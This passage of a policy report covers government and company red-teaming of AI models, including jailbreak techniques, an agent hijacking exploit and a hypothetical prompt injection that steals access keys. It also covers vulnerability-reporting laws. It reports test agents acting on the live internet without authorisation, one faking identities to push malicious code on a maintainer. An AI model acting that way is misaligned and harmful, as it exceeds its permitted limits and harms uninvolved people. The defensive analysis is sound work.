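Tests of AI models are also harder to keep secret. NIST can run face recognition software on its own computers, but a leading AI model usually stays on its developer's servers, where the developer could see the test messages and later train on them. NIST would need either an agreement that forbids this or a steady supply of new messages.

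In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that could grow into such a test bed. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. These data resemble the hidden photographs, although grading a model's performance on ordinary tasks is different from measuring how well it resists attack. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised testing tools because AI is improving faster than people's ability to check it. Taylor set up the testing centre at NIST and now runs an AI company.

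### What government testers found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI studied the product before its release and then attacked the released version. It found two conventional software flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections.

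They then combined the two flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This case shows the value of testers who understand both conventional software and AI. A specialist in only one might have dismissed the software flaws or failed to turn the hijacking into a serious break-in. The attack relied on conventional flaws, which is probably why OpenAI could fix the problem so quickly.

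From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to get past the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed some of its product code, corrected the way it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect harmful requests. It also fixed configuration errors that let harmful material through without moderation. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

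UK AISI had much better access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

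CAISI and UK AISI also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect and prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that disguised harmful text, split it into harmless-looking parts, or misled the filters with planted instructions. The testers also built a system that automatically turned weak jailbreaks into stronger ones. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single example. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the testers found or how long the repairs took.

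### How far to trust these accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the detailed accounts themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that refer readers to the companies' posts. Both companies gain from looking cooperative, and neither listed the flaws it had decided not to fix.

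Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent an attack that worked half the time on its own product, so the evidence that government testers can find serious flaws is fairly strong. What they add to other testing is less clear. OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into its own and other outside tests of its biological safeguards, and someone else might have found the same flaws later. Anthropic thinks the methods complement each other because public bounties produce many varied reports and specialist teams find subtler problems.

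CAISI can test some models without their developers' help because anyone can download them. In September 2025, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on the American models. When a common jailbreaking method was used, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Such results come closest to what participants in the 2022 workshop wanted, since a company choosing a model can use them directly. But CAISI's duties include promoting American AI abroad, so its findings would be more convincing if it published equally detailed results on American products.

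Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing that UK AISI missed, or the companies may have left its findings out.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. *Policy Pulse* reported that some of the work would happen in classified settings and cover cyberattacks and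 biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that the agency had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The five agreements cover most of the leading American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

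It was unclear which standards CAISI would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". If testers assume the attacker is a lone amateur, for example, their results reveal little about what a foreign intelligence agency could do with the same model. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, Transformer reported.

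### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Four weeks after the agreements, the executive order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse also set up a separate testing scheme. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role.

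Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose these partners together. This limited release may come well before the public one.

The benchmark mainly measures what a model could do to other people's software. An email assistant that was poor at hacking but obeyed every stranger's instructions would fall outside the scheme, despite having a serious AI vulnerability. The access could still help testers find such flaws, but section 3 doesn't require them to look. The NSA and its partners could fix this by testing every model they receive for prompt injection and jailbreaks.

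A White House official said on 3 August that the tests were final but gave no details of the measurements or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that nobody had set criteria for trusted partners. It proposed that NIST publish criteria and that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors of the testing standards.

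### Classified and published results

The administration has kept both the framework and the results secret. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process were confidential. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the government reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project but then declined to hand over key documents.

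CAISI has also been publishing less. Reports said the administration had told it to stop releasing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded on 26 June in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn companies about unsafe models. CAISI may not have stopped publishing entirely, since NIST's page for it under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

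UK AISI publishes much more. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. *Policy Pulse* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps. These figures measure the models' hacking ability, not their flaws, but a company can use them to judge how quickly it needs to improve its defences. Readers can also look for weaknesses in the method. UK AISI said that future tests would include active defenders, which suggests that the April figures may overstate how well the model would do against an alert company.

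The government has good reasons to keep some results secret. A benchmark may rely on unpatched flaws or intelligence about foreign hackers, and published test questions can end up in a model's training data. But the government could keep the prompts and exploit details private and still publish the model version it tested, the types of attack, the number of serious flaws, how many days each took to fix and the result of a second test. Section 3 already allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so this wouldn't require a new order.

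Publishing the results would also help show whether the scheme works. If CAISI reported 20 serious flaws and developers fixed 18 within a month, Congress would have a reason to fund more testing. If CAISI found none in a year, someone should check whether the models were secure or the tests were weak.

### Voluntary access and small teams

The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. Companies that join may face more probing questions about their training data and internal tests. The most careful developers could therefore get the most scrutiny, because those with something to hide can decline to join.

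Testers also can't make anyone act on what they find. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government cut off access to it in 2026. But Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and outside advisers fought over.

CAISI is also short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and said UK AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

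Even a well-run team would struggle to keep up with new models, because every release adds work. Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers each release four major versions a year, and a thorough test of each version takes six people four weeks. That comes to 480 person-weeks of work a year, or more than ten people working full-time, before anyone checks a fix or tests a model from a smaller company.

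Results also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 only a month after ChatGPT Agent, and a new model may resist an old attack or be vulnerable again to one that an earlier version resisted. Testers could rerun old attacks automatically on each new version, as Cattell and colleagues proposed for flaw reports, so that specialists could focus on finding new attacks. Published results should include the model version and test date so that readers don't assume they apply to later versions.

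CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days of the appointment, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A fixed rule on what CAISI publishes, and when, would make interference harder whichever office CAISI reports to.

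### When a test reaches real people

Tests of a model's hacking ability can cause harm. From 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges with several models. In ten attempts, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed because the maintainer, who hadn't agreed to take part in the test, refused the code, not because the testers stopped it. UK AISI found no resulting harm. Willison (2026), who quoted the institute's technical report, noted that the institute had run the models with their safety filters off.

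Testers turn the filters off to learn what a model can do if an attacker gets past them. UK AISI also said that the conditions didn't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation. But a model without filters needs stronger barriers around it. When UK AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, so a warning in the instructions can't replace blocking the connection.

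Private tests have failed in similar ways, so leaving all testing to companies would not remove the danger. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Taylor lists incidents in which systems from OpenAI and Meta also broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

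After its incident, UK AISI began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests. It also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Most hacking tests could run on a closed network with copies of the websites and software that a model needs. If a test requires the live internet, a person should be able to stop it immediately, and the network should block every address that isn't on an approved list.

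UK AISI had published its report by 5 August, about a week after the test ended. Classified testing programmes need a similar disclosure rule, because a maintainer who receives malicious code from a government test has to know about it to check what else the agent may have changed. The NSA could promise to notify affected parties within a day or two, without revealing which model it was testing or why.

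## When should governments require action instead of offering help?

Clearinghouses, sharing centres and voluntary tests mostly reach companies that want to take part. A company that would rather keep quiet about a flaw can ignore them. A legal duty applies to that company too, but it also creates work for companies that would have acted anyway.

A legal duty is easier to justify when few companies would act voluntarily and each extra action prevents a lot of harm. As an invented example, suppose 100 companies learn that attackers are exploiting flaws in their products, and 60 of them would warn the authorities voluntarily. A new law makes 30 more do so, at $5,000 a report, and the original 60 each spend an extra $2,000 on legal checks. The law costs companies $270,000, or $9,000 for each of the 30 extra warnings. If 90 companies would have reported anyway and the law adds only five, each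 extra warning costs $41,000. Most duties now in force focus on flaws that attackers already use or on the most capable AI models.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Most of the Act, including its fines, applies only from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.

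According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the official guidance, says the duty to report continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

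Manufacturers don't have to report flaws that nobody has maliciously exploited. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of a flaw that an ethical hacker reports through a bug bounty. The manufacturer may still report such a flaw voluntarily.

The Act covers AI products without singling them out, so coverage depends mainly on where the software runs. The Act covers apps and browser extensions that users install, but usually not websites that they only visit through a browser. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software running remotely regularly falls outside the Act, so a model offered only as an online service is usually exempt.

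The exception is online processing that a covered product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed the processing or is responsible for it. If a company offers the same chatbot through a website and a phone app, the app is covered, and so, apparently, is the company's own model behind it. Oddly, the company could then have to report a flaw in that model, while a rival that offers only a website would have no duty to report the same flaw.

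Free open-source models are often exempt as well, because the Act generally applies to software supplied commercially. But a company that builds such a model into a paid product is responsible for the security of the whole product.

Jailbreaks fit the Act poorly. Active exploitation means that a malicious actor has used a flaw in a system without its owner's permission, so people who jailbreak a model on their own computer don't count, because they own the system. It is less clear whether jailbreaking a hosted model behind an app counts, since the developer owns that system and forbids jailbreaks.

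### One exploited flaw under the EU rules

A hypothetical company in Dublin sells an AI coding tool across the EU. Developers install the tool on their computers, and it sends requests to a model that another company hosts. An attacker hides instructions in a public code library. When the tool reads the library, it follows the instructions and sends the developer's access keys to the attacker.

A customer complains on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027. The European Commission advised in its draft guidance of March 2026 that a manufacturer becomes aware once a prompt initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the flaw. The Dublin company reaches that degree of certainty at noon.

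| Who acts | What they send | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's maker | An early warning | Ireland's national response team and ENISA, through one online platform | Noon on Tuesday 2 February |
| The tool's maker | General information about the flaw and the attack, and an initial assessment | The same two bodies | Noon on Thursday 4 February |
| Ireland's response team | The notification | Response teams in other EU countries where the tool is on sale | Without delay |
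| The tool's maker | A warning, with any steps users can take | Affected users, and all users where appropriate | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |
| The tool's maker | A final report | Ireland's response team and ENISA | 24 February, if a mitigation is available on 10 February |

The report goes to Ireland because the company makes most of its decisions about product security there. If the company doesn't warn its users in time, the response teams can do so themselves.

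The final report is due within 14 days of a mitigation, even if there is no full fix. For example, the maker could stop the tool from reading access keys while it handles outside code, and report that measure without claiming to have fixed prompt injection. But if the maker never produces a fix or mitigation, the final report is never due. The Commission could close this gap by asking for a progress report after, say, 30 days.

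The company that hosts the model may not be told about the flaw. The draft guidance treats another company's online service much like a component of the tool. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to report flaws in components to whoever maintains them, but not flaws that exist only because of how the manufacturer combined a component with other code. The Dublin company could argue that this exception applies, because it had let the model reach the keys. Other tools that use the same model may be vulnerable to the same trick, but their makers don't have to report it unless attackers exploit it in their products too.

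Other EU laws could require more reports. If the attacker steals personal data, the company that controls the data must normally tell a data protection authority within 72 hours. The model's developer might also have to report under the AI Act, but only if the model is one of the most capable and the theft leads to serious harm. The theft of a few keys probably wouldn't count as serious harm, but a hospital shutdown that resulted from it might.

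### The platform's first months

ENISA opened the reporting platform on the day the duty took effect. No public figures yet show how many reports it has received or whether they led to faster fixes, and ENISA's first trend report isn't due until September 2028. Monthly counts, with a separate total for AI products, would show much sooner whether companies are using the platform to report flaws in AI products.

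In October 2026, the platform worked only in English and couldn't accept reports from a company's software, so staff had to fill in the forms by hand. It also couldn't accept voluntary reports, so a company that wanted to warn the authorities about an unexploited prompt injection had to contact a national team directly.

One fault disadvantaged companies that reported quickly. The countdown to the second report ran for 48 hours from the early warning, instead of 72 hours from when the company became aware of the problem. A company that sent its warning after two hours would therefore appear late after 50 hours, although it legally had 72. ENISA plans to correct this.

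ENISA has avoided one likely source of delay by letting a company's representative file up to 20 reports before the national response team has confirmed that they work for the company. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* also gives an emergency email address, but companies can use it only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, and they must still file the formal report afterwards.

### Duties on the most capable models

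The EU AI Act covers models that developers offer only online, which the Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, protect them and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

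The AI Act's preamble lists the "circumvention of safety measures" among the risks that developers should consider when they protect such a model. This gives the AI Office a basis for asking how a developer deals with jailbreaks, which few other laws offer. The reporting duty is much narrower because it covers serious incidents, which involve harm such as a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it wouldn't count.

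A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for developers who sign it. They should send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model, and within ten days if the model is involved in a death. The five-day rule is the most relevant to AI vulnerabilities because it can apply before a theft has hurt anybody.

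California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased models from theft, and face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

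The California law is stricter about harm than about vulnerabilities. Theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer must also report when a model deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such a report may reveal a dangerous weakness before anyone gets hurt, but developers don't have to report an ordinary prompt injection or an unused jailbreak.

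The simplest improvement to either law would be to require developers to confidentially report universal jailbreaks that give real help with mass-casualty weapons, even if no one has misused them. Developers already know how to judge such jailbreaks, because they pay bounties for them. A public body could then warn other developers before an attacker tries the same method on their models. The requirement should cover only the most serious cases, or that body would receive thousands of prompts that produce nothing dangerous.

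### Deadlines for federal agencies

Governments can require people to fix flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian federal agencies to deal quickly with high-risk flaws and lets them postpone the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and helps attackers exploit them sooner.

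The deadline depends on four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much damage it can do to the system. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether attackers have already broken in. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines.

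Few flaws should need a fix within three days, so the deadline may be more realistic than it sounds. Paubox, an email security company, reports that only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency fell into the three-day group, and that 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. It also reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Those last two figures aren't limited to agencies, so they don't show how well agencies follow orders.

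CISA's earlier directive, from 2021, required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out. Publishing each agency's record after a delay of some months would pressure the slowest agencies without revealing to attackers which flaws were still open.

The catalogue can include flaws in AI products. In May 2025 CISA added an ordinary software bug in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. The bug let strangers run code on a server without logging in. To list a flaw, CISA usually requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action that users can take. An exploited prompt injection in a named product could meet all three requirements, but most jailbreaks would lack a CVE identifier.

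*Policy Pulse* reported that CISA had opened a public form for nominating exploited flaws for the catalogue, so a researcher who sees attackers hijacking an AI assistant can ask CISA to add the flaw they are using. If CISA agrees, federal agencies must deal with it by a deadline, even if the vendor has said little in public.

### What a deadline means without a patch

CISA's catalogue already partly addresses flaws that nobody can patch in time. Its usual instruction is to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there are none.

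If an AI office assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, an agency using it could have three days to stop it from sending messages and limit which files it can read. The vendor could then have 30 days to rerun the attack and report how often it still works. Before the agency restores the assistant's full access, a named official should have to accept the remaining risk in writing. The agency and vendor can meet these deadlines even if no complete fix exists.

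If a deadline only requires the known attack to fail, the vendor could block that attack's exact wording within an hour and declare the flaw fixed. The deadline should instead require limits on what the assistant can do.

The Cyber Resilience Act allows this. From December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", but according to the Commission's FAQs, workarounds and instructions for disabling a feature can count as remedies. In exceptional cases, a manufacturer that can't deal with a very serious flaw may have to recall the product.

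The Act will also require products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they enter the market, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. The draft guidance treats this requirement as a matter of risk, so a manufacturer can probably sell an assistant if it has reduced the danger enough. A literal reading might ban almost every assistant that reads outside text. Orrick notes that if the available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an assistant, this could mean selling a version that drafts emails but can't send them.

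Adding new capabilities to an AI product may require a new assessment. In the draft guidance's example, a dashboard only displays data from machines until an update lets it control them. The Commission would treat the updated dashboard as a new product. By the same reasoning, a coding tool that gains the ability to run commands might need a new assessment, unless the manufacturer had planned for that risk from the start.

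### Security terms in government contracts

A government can require more from its suppliers than the law requires from everyone. This is particularly useful for AI that runs online, which many product rules don't cover. Suppliers often run the same service for all their customers, so a change they make for a government may protect others too.

In its directive, CISA tells agencies to review their contracts with the companies that support or run agency systems, but the directive doesn't bind those companies, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, went further. On 16 June, it announced that it would make its new rules for detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December, to match CISA's directive (FedRAMP, 2026).

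An AI assistant sold to agencies as a cloud service can fall under these rules, which should help most with ordinary bugs in the software around the model. CISA's four criteria work less well for prompt injection, because the catalogue may not list the flaw and its impact depends on what each agency lets the assistant do.

An agency's contract for an AI assistant could fill this gap by requiring the supplier to warn the agency within 72 hours of learning that attackers have hijacked the assistant, even if the flaw has no identifier. The warning should name the functions to turn off. The contract could also let the agency suspend the service without penalty while the supplier works on a mitigation. Otherwise, the agency might keep a vulnerable assistant running because it has already paid for the year.

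Contract terms don't protect people who use products the government doesn't buy. Small suppliers may drop out if the terms cost too much, and if only a few companies make models good enough for the work, those companies may refuse them. Terms are most likely to succeed if several agencies or governments ask for the same ones.

### Powers that regulators already have

Participants in the 2022 workshop wanted US agencies to clarify their existing powers before Congress wrote new laws. Musser and colleagues recommended that every agency with authority over cybersecurity explain how AI fits into its rules and publish concrete guidance on minimum security standards. They thought it was too early for a comprehensive law on liability for AI vulnerabilities.

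The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could act against unfair security practices or deceptive security claims. It has brought scores of cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data, on the theory that poor security can be an unfair business practice. Musser and colleagues warned that the FTC's authority to do this is uncertain. Its authority is clearer when a company makes false claims. If a vendor advertises an assistant as secure against attack, but foreseeable flaws leave it vulnerable, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive.

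The FTC has used this approach against an AI company, though not over an AI vulnerability. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons. The agency doesn't appear to have published minimum security standards for AI or explained when it would be unfair to sell an assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Some industry regulators have done more. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration named data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that makers of AI medical devices should consider when they apply for approval. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that New York's financial regulator has advised the firms it supervises to review whether they find and fix vulnerabilities quickly enough, now that frontier models can speed up attacks. That advice mainly concerns flaws that AI finds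 in ordinary software, but a bank could apply the same review to its AI systems.

These two regulators already approve products or supervise firms, so they can ask about AI security as part of that work. The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Clarifying existing powers takes little effort and is worth doing first, as the workshop advised, but it can't give an agency new ones. If it's unclear whether the FTC can require reasonable security, only Congress or the courts can settle the question.

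### Objections to mandatory reporting

The EU's 24-hour rule raises the same worries about leaks and government spying as Gold Eagle does. Dozens of security experts voiced them in an open letter in October 2023. A report may reach national teams in many countries, which makes a leak more likely.

The requirement covers only exploited flaws, which at least one attacker already knows about, and this answers much of the objection. The early warning also needs little technical detail. In exceptional circumstances, the manufacturer can ask the national team that first receives the report to delay passing it on, and ENISA then receives only part of the information. But a flaw known to one attacker is still less dangerous than a publicly known flaw, so companies should leave the working prompt out of the early warning and give it only to people who need it to test a mitigation.

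Companies also complain about having to file the same facts several times. *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked for a "once-only principle". Through ENISA's platform, one report serves the whole EU, but it doesn't cover reports required under other laws. The Commission has at least aligned the meaning of "becoming aware" with its rules on data breaches and on security at essential services, so the reporting deadlines should start running at the same time. It has said that guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act may come later.

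A shared form would solve more of the problem than further guidance would. A company could describe the attack once, tick the laws that apply and add only the facts each authority needs. Similarly, California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report may discourage companies from looking for attacks. The 24-hour deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an attack, and the Commission confirms in its FAQs that the reporting duty doesn't itself require companies to monitor for attacks. A company that kept no record of what its AI agent read and did would discover fewer hijackings and have fewer to report.

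The exemption for good-faith discoveries helps, because a company can test its own product without having to report every flaw it finds. Customers and researchers can also make a company aware of an attack it would rather not know about. From December 2027 manufacturers must test their products regularly, and Orrick notes that they can't just repeat the same tests as threats change.

The Act's security requirements, which also apply from that date, include recording relevant activity inside a product where the risks justify it. The Commission could specify that for an AI agent this means logging which outside content it read, which tools it then used and what data it sent. Without those records, even an honest company may be unable to tell a prompt injection from an ordinary mistake by the model, so the 24-hour deadline may never be triggered.
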